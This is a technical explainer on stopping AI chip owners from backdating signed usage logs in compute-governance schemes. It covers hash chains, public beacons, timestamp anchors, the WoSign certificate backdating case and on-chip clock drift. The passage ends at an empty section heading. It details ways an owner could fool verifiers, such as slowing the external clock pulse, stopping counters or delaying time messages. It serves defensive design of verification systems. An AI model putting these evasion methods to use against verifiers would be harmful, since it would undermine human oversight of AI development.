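# Preventing backdating of AI chip usage records with secure clocks and external time anchors

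## Usage records and the owner who controls the clock

AI chips are the specialised processors, mostly graphics processors (GPUs) from Nvidia, on which companies train and run large AI models. Training a leading model takes thousands of these chips for weeks or months, and only a few firms can make the chips. That makes them a convenient place to check whether a developer keeps to a rule. Several proposals would have each chip keep a log of its own work. A usage record is an entry in this log, written and signed by the chip. The owner is the party that physically holds the chip, usually a company that runs a data centre. The verifier is the party that later checks the records, and may be a regulator, a treaty inspector or a customer.

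Much of a usage record's value lies in its date, because laws take effect on a certain day and permits expire. But the owner controls the chip's building, power supply and network, and can often set the clock that the chip uses. Backdating a record means giving it a date earlier than when the chip made it. Engineers can defend against this with clocks inside the chip, signed statements of the time from outside services, public random numbers that nobody could have known in advance, and regular deposits of the log with outside parties. These defences provide different kinds of evidence and rest on different assumptions.

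### Who wants the records

Governments already base rules on computing power, but they mostly rely on the figures developers report. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) found that neither the EU, the United States nor the United Kingdom had an independent technical way to check the numbers that companies report.

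Treaties would need more than that, since rival states have less reason to believe each other. Under the agreement in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026), inspectors would confirm that declared chips do only permitted work, such as running existing models, rather than large-scale training.

### Two proposals

*What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) proposes a design that needs little new hardware. During training, a model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts, are split across the chips' fast memory. At random moments, each chip's firmware, the low-level code beneath the owner's software, would interrupt the work and copy that chip's share of the weights to the owner's storage. It would also compute a short fingerprint of the copied weights and either keep it in memory that only the firmware can write or send it to a server that the verifier trusts.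 The timing must be random because an owner who knew the schedule could swap in innocuous weights just beforehand. Later, an inspector would read the fingerprints off the chip and ask the owner for the matching weights and a transcript of the training run: the data, the settings and the intermediate versions of the model. Shavit concedes that nobody yet has a provably secure test for a faked transcript.

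Shavit assumes that each chip takes a snapshot only once every ten days on average, which gives it a 95% chance of taking at least one in a month (1 − e^(−0.1 × 30) ≈ 0.95). If an owner with 100,000 chips trained a model to twice a limit of about 10^25 operations, inspectors would need to examine about 770 chips a year to have a 90% chance of catching the run. Taking so few snapshots keeps the scheme's burden low, but a given chip may retain only one or two records of a forbidden run, so a false date on a single record can matter a good deal.

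Petrie, Aarne and colleagues (2025), in *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute*, propose a design called flexHEG, which puts the AI chip in a tamper-proof enclosure with a second, much simpler processor. This "guarantee processor" sits between the chip and the outside world, reads the data and instructions that pass, and signs claims about them with a secret key. If someone breaks into the enclosure, a separate mechanism wipes the key.

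*Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) describes ways to use a guarantee processor, the simplest of which is to keep a log. The processor fingerprints the chip's memory at random points, as in Shavit's scheme, and can also record which programs the chip ran and how it communicated with other chips. An auditor later asks the developer for the full snapshots and for the code and data that explain how one led to the next. To protect trade secrets, the log could stay on the processor unless an incident calls for it, as with an aircraft's black box, or go to regulators after a delay. The report lists a reliable real-time clock among the processor's requirements.

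Petrie and Aarne give an example in which chips stop any run at 10^26 operations. An owner could still reach 10^27 by feeding the result of each run into the next as "outside data". Petrie and Aarne would therefore let a chip accept large amounts of outside data only if someone had seen the data's fingerprint about three months before. Ten runs in a row would then take at least 30 months. An owner who could make fresh data look three months old would avoid this delay.

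### What exists in late 2026

Both designs are still proposals. Ansari rates on-chip metering of computation as "requires R&D" and points to a lack of working prototypes. Ansari also cites an estimate that development would take 18 months to four years, and that it would take four more years for enough chips to carry the technology.

Some of the parts already exist. Nvidia's H100 chip has counters for operations and memory traffic, but O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues (2025) note in *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* that the user can reset such counters. Petrie and Aarne mention a flexHEG prototype that measures power draw. They also say that two companies, Mithril Security and EQTY Lab, were working in 2025 on signed records of how a model was trained, using security features already present in commercial processors. These records are probably the closest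 thing to a usage log in practice, though they cover only owners who choose to run the software.

Lawmakers in Washington have focused on where chips are. The Chip Security Act, quoted in Rehman's *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (2026), asks for a way to verify whether an exported chip "has been illegally diverted". The options in the bill are inspections, company attestations and location signals, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). In mid-November 2026 Congress was still deciding whether to add the Act to the annual defence bill. According to *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (2026), even location checks "do not exist on current hardware". No regulator or treaty body is publicly known to collect signed usage records from AI chips.

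### The cryptography in a signed log

A hash function turns data of any length into a short string of fixed length, and even a tiny change in the data gives a completely different string. Under SHA-256, a common standard, the hash of "hello" begins 2cf24dba and the hash of "Hello" begins 185f8db3. Nobody knows a practical way to find two inputs with the same SHA-256 hash. The "fingerprints" above are hashes. The chip stores 32 bytes instead of gigabytes of weights, and only the original weights will match those bytes later.

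A digital signature uses a pair of keys: a private key, which the chip keeps secret, and a public key, which anyone may have. If the chip signs "job 12: 500 hours" and the owner changes 500 to 50, the check against the public key fails. O'Gara and colleagues propose that the chip generate the pair itself and share the public key before it takes any measurements. A valid signature shows that the holder of the private key signed that exact record, but not whether the record is true or when it was signed.

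A nonce is a number used only once. The verifier sends the chip 7319 (in practice a much longer random number), and the chip signs its answer together with 7319. An answer from last week cannot contain that number, so this one must be new. The method requires the verifier and the chip to be connected at that moment.

In a hash chain, each log entry contains the hash of the entry before it. Altering entry 1 changes its hash, which then no longer matches the copy in entry 2. Correcting that copy changes the hash of entry 2, which then no longer matches the copy in entry 3, and so on up to the newest entry. The hash of the newest entry is the log head. Anyone who holds a copy of the log head can detect a change anywhere earlier in the log.

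A Merkle tree commits to a whole batch of entries and lets the owner reveal one without the others. For entries A, B, C and D, the owner hashes each entry, hashes the results in pairs (A with B, C with D), and hashes the two pair-hashes into a single root. To prove that C belongs to the batch, the owner hands over C, the hash of D and the pair-hash of A and B, and the verifier recomputes the root. The proof stays small even for large batches. Petrie and Aarne estimate that an AI chip may run ten small programs a second, each taking about a kilobyte to describe. That is 864,000 entries, or 864 megabytes, a day, but the proof for any one entry needs only 20 hashes, or 640 bytes.

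### A valid chain in one afternoon

Since nobody can predict a hash, entry 2 can contain the hash of entry 1 only if entry 1 already existed. A hash chain therefore proves the order of its entries, which is useful by itself. Shavit suggests that the chip log a hash of the planned training data at the start of a run. Any snapshot later in the log then shows that the owner committed to the data before knowing what weights would result.

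If a new chip with an empty log copies the date from the host computer that controls it, the owner can backdate its usage records by changing the host's clock. On the afternoon of 5 July, for example, the owner could run three ten-minute jobs with the clock set to 27 June for the first, 28 June for the second and 29 June for the third. The log would then show one job on each of those days.

| Entry | Date in the record | When the chip really wrote it |
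|---|---|---|
| 1 | 27 June, 09:00 | 5 July, 14:10 |
| 2 | 28 June, 09:00 | 5 July, 14:25 |
| 3 | 29 June, 09:00 | 5 July, 14:40 |

An owner who controls a chip's clock can produce a usage log that passes every check although all its dates are wrong. The signatures are genuine because the chip signed the entries, the hashes match, and the dates rise in order. The hash chain shows the order in which the entries were made, and the verifier can see that the written dates follow the same order, but no check compares a written date with the true time.

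### What the owner can do

Shavit treats the owner as a "covert adversary", one that will break a rule only if it can still look compliant afterwards. Such an owner allows inspections but uses the ordinary powers of anyone who runs a data centre. It sets the software time on its machines, cuts the network link, switches a chip off for as long as it likes, and chooses which records to hand over.

A chip that goes offline is not suspicious by itself. Some secure data centres stay offline on purpose, and Shavit's scheme allows for that by keeping the hashes on the chip. Interruptions are also routine. Petrie and Aarne cite Meta's Llama 3 training run, which used 16,000 H100 chips and was interrupted 466 times in 54 days. Hardware faults caused most of the unexpected interruptions. A verifier that treated every offline chip as evidence of cheating would accuse honest owners too.

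In this basic case the chip itself remains sound. It runs the firmware that the chipmaker approved, and the private key never leaves it.

A stronger attacker is an owner who has extracted the signing key and so no longer needs the chip to make records. This owner can write them on a laptop, with any content and any date, and every signature will be valid. How likely this is depends on who the owner is. Shavit takes it as generally understood that someone with unlimited physical access can defeat a chip's protections, and relies on inspectors to find the damage afterwards. Petrie and Aarne think that state attackers can probably break the best current enclosures, at a cost per device that is hard to estimate. They expect a cheating company to involve only a few trusted employees, while a state might assign hundreds of specialists.

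### A record from 3 July that reads 29 June

Suppose a rule takes effect on 1 July and requires a permit for large training runs. On 3 July a chip does work covered by the rule, and the owner has no permit. The owner wants to backdate the record by four days, to 29 June, when no permit was necessary.

On a sound chip, the hash chain makes backdating slightly harder. If the log already holds honest entries from 30 June and 2 July, a new record dated 29 June would come after them in the chain and be visibly out of order. The owner therefore has to prepare. It can leave the chip idle after an entry on 28 June, set the clock to 29 June when the covered work begins on 3 July, and correct the clock afterwards. The log then shows an unremarkable idle period after 29 June. An owner who plans further ahead can switch the chip off for four days in May and restart it with the clock where it stopped.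 Every later record is then dated four days early, so the work of 3 July is dated 29 June without further effort, and the log has no gap.

An owner who has the signing key can skip the preparation and write a new chain. The new chain puts the covered work at 29 June, followed by the entries of 30 June and 2 July, with new signatures on every entry. A verifier who never saw the old chain can compare the new one only with whatever the chip still holds in its protected memory, and only if an inspector gets to read that memory.

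Postdating, the reverse of backdating, means giving a record a date later than when it was made. For example, on 28 June the owner might produce a record of harmless work and date it 3 July, as an alibi for that day. The alibi helps only if the record of what the chip really did on 3 July is missing.

More reliable dates do not help when records are missing. Removing an entry from the middle of a hash chain breaks the chain, but leaving off the newest entries does not, so the owner can hand over a log that stops on 28 June and say that the chip was off after that. To address omissions, Shavit proposes a registry of who owns which chips and physical inspection of a random sample, so that an owner cannot count on hiding every incriminating chip. However, firmware cannot yet reliably tell AI training from other heavy computing such as climate modelling, so Shavit would exempt some chips from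 logging, and the guarantee covers only the chips that the owner agrees to have monitored.

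## Evidence that a record was made after, or before, a given moment

A date in a signed message is only as reliable as the clock it came from. NIST, the US standards agency, says in its guidance on digital signatures that a signing time written by the signer gives no assurance unless the verifier has reason to trust it. NIST suggests that the signer include data supplied by the verifier, or that a trusted authority sign a timestamp. Both methods add evidence that the signer does not control. Such evidence can show that a record was made after a given moment or before one, and a verifier usually needs to establish both.

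### The two bounds

A record that contains a value nobody could have known before time t must have been made at or after t. Kidnappers rely on this when they photograph a hostage with the day's newspaper. In *Best internet crypto clock* (2014), a thread on a cryptography mailing list, Kelsey suggested using the front page of the New York Times, sports scores and stock prices. A usage record would more likely contain a beacon value, which is an unpredictable random number that a public service publishes at a known time. NIST runs a beacon that posts 512 random bits every 60 seconds.

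A reply in the same thread pointed out that such a value does little until someone binds it to something else. In a usage log, the chip has to put the value into the entry before it computes the entry's hash and signature. If the owner could attach the value afterwards, it would be evidence only of when it was attached, not of when the chip made the entry.

Evidence that a record existed by a given time comes from outside the record. Haber and Stornetta's 1991 paper on digital time-stamping starts from an old method, in which a person mails themselves a description of an idea and leaves the envelope sealed, so that the postmark shows the letter is at least that old. In the digital version, the record's owner sends its 32-byte hash to an outsider, who notes the time of receipt. A verifier later recomputes the hash from the record, and a match shows that this exact record existed when the outsider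 received the hash.

The earliest-time bound fails if the owner gets the beacon value before its release, for example from an insider, because the owner can then make records in advance. The latest-time bound fails if the outsider's clock is wrong or the outsider writes down a false time of receipt. Neither bound depends on the chip's clock or on the signing key being secret, so both hold even if the owner has extracted the key and writes records on a laptop. In that case, they limit when the forgery could have been made but give no evidence about any real work.

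On a sound chip, which logs its work as it happens, the time of the record is close to the time of the work.

### The interval for one entry

A hash chain carries these bounds from one entry to the next, so an entry can have a bound without containing an outside value itself.

Let T(i) be the true time at which the i-th log entry was created. The chain fixes the order of the entries, so T(1) ≤ T(2) ≤ T(3), and so on to the end of the log.

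Suppose entry 3 contains a beacon value that became public on 1 July at 08:00. Then T(3) is no earlier than that, and neither is T(4), T(5) or any later one. Entry i inherits such a bound from every entry before it, and the latest of these bounds is the strongest. The lower end of the interval is therefore

L(i) = the latest publication time among the outside values in entries 1 to i.

For the upper end, suppose an outsider received the hash of entry 5 on 2 July at 18:00. A log head lodged in this way is called an anchor. Entry 5 existed by then, and so did entries 1 to 4, because entry 5 depends on their hashes. Entry i inherits a bound from every later entry with an anchor, and the earliest of these is the strongest:

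U(i) = the earliest receipt time among the anchors of entry i or any later entry.

The true time lies between the two: L(i) ≤ T(i) ≤ U(i). Here is a log of six entries:

| Entry | Outside value in it (publication time) | Anchor (receipt time) | Interval for the entry |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 28 June, 08:00 | none | 28 June, 08:00 to 29 June, 18:00 |
| 2 | none | 29 June, 18:00 | 28 June, 08:00 to 29 June, 18:00 |
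| 3 | 1 July, 08:00 | none | 1 July, 08:00 to 2 July, 18:00 |
| 4 | none | none | 1 July, 08:00 to 2 July, 18:00 |
| 5 | none | 2 July, 18:00 | 1 July, 08:00 to 2 July, 18:00 |
| 6 | 30 June, 08:00 | none | 1 July, 08:00 onwards |

Entry 4 has no value and no anchor of its own, but the entries around it narrow its time to a 34-hour window. Entry 6 contains a value from 30 June, which has no effect because entry 3 already set a later lower bound. Entry 6 has no upper bound until somebody submits a newer log head.

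Schneier's *Applied Cryptography, Second Edition* describes a timestamping service that links every customer's request to the requests before and after it. In the book's example, this "sandwiches Alice's request in time" between the earlier request and the later one.

A verifier cannot refute a written date that falls inside the interval. But the true time is also inside the interval, so the date is off by at most the interval's width. A verifier that accepts dates only when the interval is a day or less therefore limits the error to a day. The owner can widen the interval by leaving out values or anchors, and the verifier has to decide how to treat such omissions.

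If the earliest time a record could have been made comes out later than the latest time, one of the outside parties has made a mistake or cheated. For example, a beacon value may have become known early, or the party that received the anchor may have had a slow clock.

### Three false dates

In the running example, the owner needs a permit for the work of 3 July and has none. Suppose the verifier now requires every entry to contain a beacon value from shortly before its written date, and requires the owner to deposit the log head with an outsider every evening at 18:00. The table shows the result for three false records.

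| Record | True time | Written date | Interval | What gives it away |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Backdated, with an old beacon value | 3 July, 10:00 | 29 June, 10:00 | 29 June, 09:59 to 3 July, 18:00 | No anchor between 29 June and 3 July |
| Prepared in advance | 28 June, 10:00 | 3 July, 10:00 | 28 June, 09:59 to 3 July, 18:00 | No beacon value from 3 July |
| Backdated, after an entry with a 2 July value | 3 July, 10:00 | 29 June, 10:00 | 2 July, 15:00 to 3 July, 18:00 | Written date earlier than the interval |

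**Backdated, with an old beacon value.** On 3 July the owner backdates an entry to 29 June. The value that the beacon published on 29 June at 09:59 is still public, so the owner looks it up and feeds it to the chip, which puts it in the entry. The entry passes the beacon test because the value and the written date are a minute apart. Only the anchors show a discrepancy. An outsider should have received a log head covering this entry on the evening of 29 June, but the earliest one that covers it arrived on 3 July.

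This gap in the evidence doesn't prove a lie, because a chip that did the work on 29 June and then lost its network link for four days would leave the same interval. Older log heads from the days in between don't show when the record was made, since an owner can lodge an old head while the chip holds newer entries. When an early date would favour the owner, the sensible policy is to count the record as made at the end of its interval. This record would then count as made on 3 July and need a permit. An honest owner whose network failed across the 1 July deadline would also need a permit for work done before it.

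An owner could prepare a false record for 3 July by having the chip write it on 28 June and holding back the log head until the evening of 3 July. The anchor would then arrive on time, so the record would pass the anchor test. It would fail the beacon test, because nobody knew the 3 July values on 28 June and guessing a 512-bit value is infeasible. The owner could add a fresh value in the next entry on 3 July, but an outside value only shows that the entry containing it and later entries were made after the value became known. The earliest possible date for the prepared entry would still be 28 June. If the owner lodged the log head on 28 June, the outsider would already hold the hash of a record dated 3 July, which would show that the date was false.

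Suppose the chip has already logged a beacon value from 2 July at 15:00, and the owner then adds an entry for the covered work, backdated to 29 June with a matching old beacon value. The chain order puts the new entry after 2 July, so the written date is impossible. The verifier can see this without an anchor, and no innocent network failure would explain it.

Beacons alone stop postdating but not backdating, because the owner controls what reaches the chip and can deliver every beacon value late. If a chip's clock has run four days behind since May and its owner also delivers every value four days late, each entry will contain the value that matches its false date, and the beacon test will pass for months.

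Beacons help against backdating once a fresh value is in the log, because no later entry can then be credibly dated earlier than that value. An owner who wants to keep the four-day lag must therefore block every current value. A verifier can use this around a deadline. For example, if inspectors have every chip log a beacon value from the morning of 1 July, and watch it happen, nothing an uncompromised chip logs afterwards can pass for June work. The inspectors would have to reach the chips without going through the owner's network, or demand an answer within seconds.

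### WoSign's December certificates

In 2016, browser makers caught WoSign, a Chinese certificate authority, backdating certificates to get around a deadline. Certificate authorities sign the certificates that browsers use to check that a website is genuine. *WoSign and StartCom*, an investigation by Firefox's maker, Mozilla, explains that the authority chooses each certificate's issue date, and no cryptography ties that date to the moment of signing. A chip owner who holds the signing key could backdate usage records in the same way.

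From 1 January 2016, industry rules forbade new certificates that used SHA-1, a hash function that was no longer secure. Browsers enforced the rule by refusing SHA-1 certificates with an issue date on or after that day. Some businesses, including payment processors, had old equipment that could not handle the replacement, so there was demand for SHA-1 certificates dated December 2015.

In June 2016, testers at the security firm Computest received backdated certificates from an automated service run by StartCom, an Israeli certificate authority that WoSign had bought without telling Mozilla. Wilson's *WoSign issued SHA-1 SSL certs and backdated the issuance date on SSL* records that the SHA-1 certificates they received on 23 and 28 June had the issue date 20 December 2015. WoSign replied that this was the day it had stopped using the code in question.

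Thijs Alkemade of Computest then searched WoSign's published certificates and found six more that proved the backdating on their own. They contained timestamps from Certificate Transparency, a system of public certificate logs that Google invented. The table combines the data in Mozilla's *CA/WoSign Issues*, with times in GMT.

| Website | Issue date that WoSign wrote | Log timestamp inside the certificate | Gap in full days |
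|---|---|---|---|
| modai.cc | 20 December 2015, 12:02 | 31 December 2015, 10:20 | 10 |
| passport.huayingjuhe.com | 20 December 2015, 03:40 | 31 December 2015, 10:24 | 11 |
| puxbao.com | 20 December 2015, 07:49 | 31 December 2015, 10:30 | 11 |
| yffsc.com | 19 December 2015, 20:37 | 4 January 2016, 10:11 | 15 |
| congfubao.com | 20 December 2015, 08:29 | 5 January 2016, 05:52 | 15 |
| my.xbniao.com | 20 December 2015, 07:48 | 18 January 2016, 05:33 | 28 |

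An embedded timestamp sets an earliest-time bound on when a certificate was signed. The authority first sends the log a draft of the certificate. The log signs a statement of when it received the draft, and the authority copies that statement into the final certificate and signs the whole. WoSign's certificate for my.xbniao.com contains a timestamp of 18 January, so WoSign must have signed it on or after that date. This contradicts the certificate's written issue date, which is 28 days earlier. The argument assumes only that the log's clock was right.

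WoSign could not have avoided this by choosing an older timestamp, the way the owner in the running example chose an older beacon value. Anyone can use an old beacon value, because the values are the same for everyone and stay public. A log makes each timestamp for one particular certificate when it receives the draft, so a request in January gets a January timestamp.

These gaps were unusual for WoSign certificates of this type. Mozilla counted 898 with embedded timestamps over the company's whole history, and apart from these six, none had a gap of more than 51 hours. Most gaps were under three hours.

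The six were extended-validation certificates, a premium kind that needed embedded timestamps to get a special display in Chrome. For most of the rest there was only circumstantial evidence. Mozilla's investigation found 62 certificates dated Sunday, 20 December 2015, with times spread over all 24 hours. WoSign's staff evidently issued this style of certificate by hand, since the dates almost always fell on Chinese working days and the times showed a gap for lunch. Mozilla thought it highly unlikely that employees had worked a 24-hour shift that Sunday, which makes backdating probable but doesn't prove it.

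An earlier version of Mozilla's *CA/WoSign Issues* also used the order of entries in a log as evidence. Entries in WoSign's own public log ran roughly by date up to 31 December, followed by 64 entries dated 20 December. That looks like the third false record above. The current version of the page omits this argument, which is weaker than the one from a hash chain because WoSign had uploaded its 2015 certificates in bulk during the inquiry. The order showed when WoSign uploaded each certificate and only suggested when it had signed them.

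A latest-time bound alone could not show whether a certificate for Tyro, an Australian payments company, had been backdated. Tyro's old certificate expired on 7 June 2016. A SHA-1 replacement from StartCom, dated 20 December 2015, first appeared in a public log on 8 June. The log entry showed that the replacement existed by 8 June, which would also be true if it had been issued in December. Mozilla therefore had to argue that the December date was implausible, because Tyro would have had to order from an unfamiliar supplier six months early, during days when StartCom's website was closed for an upgrade.

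On 16 September WoSign (2016) admitted to eight wrongly issued certificates, blamed software bugs, and called 47 others normal orders. Mozilla published its investigation ten days later. Coclin reports in *Trust on the Public Web* that WoSign then admitted to backdating 64 certificates. Embedded timestamps had proved backdating for six of these, but evasion of the deadline for only three. Without the admission, investigators would have had strong suspicions about the other 58 but no proof beyond Computest's two test certificates.

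As a penalty, Mozilla announced in *Distrusting New WoSign and StartCom Certificates* (2016) that Firefox would reject any certificate from either company dated after 21 October 2016. Mozilla also stopped accepting audits from Ernst & Young Hong Kong, which had audited WoSign. Google rejected the companies' new certificates in Chrome too, and planned to stop trusting the older ones in stages (Whalley, *Distrusting WoSign and StartCom Certificates*, 2016). In *Removing Disabled WoSign and StartCom Certificates from Firefox 58* (2017), Mozilla scheduled the removal of the companies' root certificates, on which all their other certificates depended, for January 2018.

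Firefox's new cutoff relied on the issue date, the same field that WoSign had falsified. Mozilla knew this but chose the issue date to spare existing customers. To deter further backdating, it threatened to end trust in both companies immediately and permanently if anyone found more. The threat was believable because the public can search archives of certificates, and outsiders like Computest do. Usage logs from AI chips would probably be confidential, so a regulator that copied Mozilla's approach would have far fewer people looking for false dates.

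Early in the WoSign affair, in the discussion under Markham's *Incidents involving the CA WoSign* (2016), Matt Palmer argued that WoSign's own dates were useless and that browsers should treat a certificate's earliest log timestamp as its effective date. A certificate first logged in 2016 would then be dated 2016, whatever date the authority had written in it. Mozilla adopted part of this as a condition for readmitting WoSign and StartCom. *Remediation Plan for WoSign and StartCom* (Wilson, 2016) required every certificate to embed timestamps from one Google log and at least one log that neither Google nor the authority controlled. It also required the companies' written policies to forbid backdating by more than a day.

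### A time message that arrives late

When a chip asks an outside server for the time, the reply passes through the owner's network, so the owner can delay it for any length of time. WoSign also requested its log timestamps over its own connection, but it had no reason to delay them.

Suppose a server signs the message "it is now 2 July, 10:00", and the chip's owner delays it until 3 July at 10:00. If the server was honest and its clock was right, it did not sign that time early, so the message still proves that the present is no earlier than 2 July, 10:00. Delay weakens this bound but never makes it false. So an owner who delays time messages can make a chip's clock run behind, which helps with backdating, but cannot push the clock ahead of the true time.

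The chip's firmware should therefore treat the date in such a message as a minimum for its clock. If the clock shows 1 July when the message of 2 July arrives, the firmware moves it forward to 2 July. If the clock already shows 3 July, the firmware leaves it unchanged. If the firmware instead set the clock to the date of every message, the owner could turn it back by replaying a message from June.

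The chip can also get an upper limit on the current time by sending a nonce with its request and having the server sign the nonce together with the time. The server must have signed after the chip sent the request, and the chip can count how long the reply took. If the server's time is m and the chip counted w seconds, the current time when the reply arrives is between m and m + w. A reply after 0.2 seconds therefore gives the time to within 0.2 seconds. If the owner holds the reply for a day, w is 86,400 seconds and the uncertainty is a full day, so the chip can discard the reply and send a new request.

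This works only while the chip's counter runs at the right speed. If the owner can freeze the counter while holding back the answer for a day, the chip will count only 0.2 seconds and accept yesterday's time as the present.

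## Clocks inside the chip

A computer keeps time with an oscillator, a counter and a date. The oscillator, usually a small piece of vibrating quartz, produces steady electrical pulses, and the counter counts them. The count starts when the power comes on, so by itself it shows only how long the machine has been running. According to *SoK*, a survey of attacks on computer clocks (Nasrullah and Anwar, 2025), the operating system turns the count into a date by dividing it by the oscillator's frequency to get seconds, then adding them to a date that came from the network.

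Suppose an oscillator is designed to produce 100 million pulses a second, and the chip receives the date 1 July, 08:00, when its counter is at zero. When the counter reaches 8.64 trillion, the firmware calculates that 86,400 seconds have passed and that it is now 2 July, 08:00. If the starting date was false, every later date is false by the same amount. If the oscillator actually produces 100,005,000 pulses a second, the clock gains 4.3 seconds a day. If the power fails, the counter goes back to zero and holds no record of how long the chip was off.

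Unaccounted time is the part of a real interval that the chip's counter did not measure. In the running example, the owner switched the chip off for four days in May, and those four days are unaccounted time.

### How accurate the clocks are

Engineers give clock error in parts per million (ppm). A clock that runs one ppm fast gains a second every 11.6 days. The drift bound is the largest rate at which a clock may run fast or slow.

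The cheapest oscillator is a circuit on the chip itself. Makers of small processors typically specify an accuracy of about 1% for these on-die oscillators at room temperature, and several per cent over the full temperature range. Ordinary watch crystals, which are separate quartz components, have a tolerance of about 20 ppm at 25 °C. A temperature-compensated crystal oscillator adds a thermometer and a circuit that corrects for temperature. Analog Devices specifies the DS3231, a widely used clock chip of this kind, at 2 ppm between 0 and 40 °C and 3.5 ppm between −40 and 85 °C.

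A battery-backed real-time clock, such as the DS3231, is a crystal and a counter with their own battery, so it keeps counting while the rest of the machine is off. It is only as accurate as its crystal.

| Clock | Typical specified error | Error after a day | Error after a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| On-die oscillator at room temperature | 10,000 ppm (1%) | 14 minutes | 3.7 days |
| Watch crystal at 25 °C | 20 ppm | 1.7 seconds | 10.5 minutes |
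| DS3231 between 0 and 40 °C | 2 ppm | 0.17 seconds | 63 seconds |

Nasrullah and Anwar are much more pessimistic. They write that cheap quartz can be off by several minutes a day, and that even oven-controlled crystals, which a small heater keeps at a constant temperature, can be off by a few seconds. Three minutes a day would be about 2,100 ppm, a hundred times the usual tolerance of a watch crystal. They give no measurements to support these numbers, so the figures in the table are probably a better guide to an undisturbed clock.

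The on-die oscillator is the least accurate clock in the table, but it may be the most useful for dating usage records because it is part of the silicon and the owner can't unsolder it. If the chip receives a trustworthy time from outside once a day, an error of 14 minutes a day hardly matters to a verifier worried about records misdated by four days. A DS3231 is 5,000 times more accurate, but it sits on the circuit board, where the owner can unsolder it.

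### The drift formula

Roughtime is a draft internet protocol for getting signed times from several servers. Ladd and Dansarie (2026), in *Roughtime*, give a formula for how uncertain a clock becomes after its last comparison with a server. It has these terms:

- t is the time that the local clock shows.
- δ is how far the local clock was ahead of the server at the comparison.
- σ is the possible error in measuring δ.
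- φ is the drift bound.
- d is the number of seconds since the comparison.

The true time then lies between

t − δ − σ − dφ and t − δ + σ + dφ.

Suppose a chip compares its clock with a server on 1 July and finds that the clock is 3 seconds fast, give or take 0.2 seconds. The clock drifts by at most 50 ppm. A day later it shows 08:00:03, so the best estimate of the true time is 08:00:00. The clock could have drifted by up to 86,400 × 0.00005 = 4.3 seconds since the comparison, so the true time is within 4.5 seconds of 08:00:00. After a year without another comparison, the clock could have drifted by up to 31,536,000 × 0.00005 = 1,577 seconds, or about 26 minutes.

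Ladd and Dansarie suggest that a computer reject any new time measurement that falls outside this interval. A chip that logs its own work could do the same. It could also write the interval's width into each usage record, so that the verifier knows how much to trust the date.

A clock drifting at 50 ppm takes 219 years to fall four days behind. If the owner could not make the chip's clock drift faster than this, it would settle the running example alone, because a record dated 29 June could be wrong by some minutes but not by four days.

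But the chip measures d with the same clock. If the counter stops for four days, d comes out four days too small. The formula then gives a narrow interval that doesn't contain the true time, with no sign of an error.

### Why a datasheet figure does not bind the owner

A datasheet describes how a component behaves for a customer who wants accurate time, so a verifier must make several further assumptions to rely on the same figure when the chip's owner wants the clock to be wrong.

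The temperature has to stay within the datasheet's range, but the owner controls the cooling and can heat the board. A watch crystal runs slow when it is warmer or colder than about 25 °C, typically by 0.034 ppm times the square of the difference. At 85 °C that is 0.034 × 60² = 122 ppm, or 10.6 seconds a day. This is six times the 20 ppm tolerance, and a slow clock helps with backdating, but the error is still far less than four days. A laser can heat a crystal more precisely. Nasrullah and Anwar describe an experiment in which a crystal's frequency followed the power of a laser aimed at it. A verifier could allow for a good deal of heating by using a drift bound of, for example, 1,000 ppm, or 86 seconds a day.

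The supply voltage has to be normal too. Some on-die oscillators speed up or slow down with the voltage unless a regulator holds it steady. Too low a voltage can also make a processor skip instructions or compute wrong results. Nasrullah and Anwar point out that an attacker who lowers it just as the operating system updates its clock can corrupt the new time. Because the errors are random, this method is better for disrupting a clock than for setting it back by a chosen amount.

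The pulses have to come from the oscillator that the manufacturer fitted. Many chips receive their pulses through a pin from a crystal elsewhere on the board. An owner can replace that crystal with a signal generator, and the crystal's tolerance then no longer limits the clock's error. A generator running at half the proper frequency makes the clock lose 12 hours a day.

The chip can check whether the external pulse has been slowed by comparing it with an on-die oscillator. Since the oscillator may be several per cent off, the check has to allow a margin of that size. With a margin of 5%, an owner could still slow the external pulse by 5%, which would put the chip's clock 1.2 hours further behind each day.

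The clock's counter must never stop. A battery covers ordinary power cuts, but batteries run down and an owner can disconnect them. O'Gara and colleagues discuss how a counter can keep its value through a loss of power without a battery. One design copies the count to permanent memory at regular intervals, such as once an hour, and has a capacitor with enough charge to save the latest value when the power fails. This works well for the counters they have in mind, which count arithmetic operations, because a chip without power does no arithmetic. But time passes while the chip is off, so a clock that restarts from the saved value never runs backwards but is behind by the length of the outage.

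To deal with this, the firmware could treat the date as unknown after every restart. It would log a "power restored" entry and mark all later dates as minimum values until the chip received a fresh time from outside. The shutdown in May would then be visible in the log, but its length would not.

Finally, the software has to pass on the count unchanged. According to Nasrullah and Anwar, newer processors no longer let the operating system write to the main counter, but they have an adjustable offset, meant for virtual machines, that shifts the value programs read. Someone who controls the operating system can also change the processor's speed without updating the figure the clock software uses to convert pulses to seconds.

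Unlike an outside attacker, an owner has that control without exploiting a security flaw. The owner should not control the chip's own firmware, so flaws in protected firmware matter more here. Nasrullah and Anwar list 22 known vulnerabilities, 17 of them critical, in the protected environment of Tegra, Nvidia's line of processors for cars and other devices. These date from 2018 to 2023 and don't concern data-centre GPUs, but they show that Nvidia's protected code has had serious flaws.

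The methods differ greatly in how fast they work. This table shows how long an owner would need to make a clock four days late:

| Method | Time lost per day | Time needed to fall four days behind |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary drift of 50 ppm | 4.3 seconds | 219 years |
| Watch crystal kept at 85 °C | 10.6 seconds | about 90 years |
| External pulse slowed by 5% | 1.2 hours | 80 days |
| External pulse slowed by half | 12 hours | 8 days |
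| Counter stopped | 24 hours | 4 days |

Replacing the pulse or cutting the power is therefore a serious threat to a record's date, but heating the crystal is not. A chip designer who wants dependable dates should focus on keeping the oscillator and its battery out of the owner's reach rather than on buying a better crystal.

### Three classes of clock manipulation

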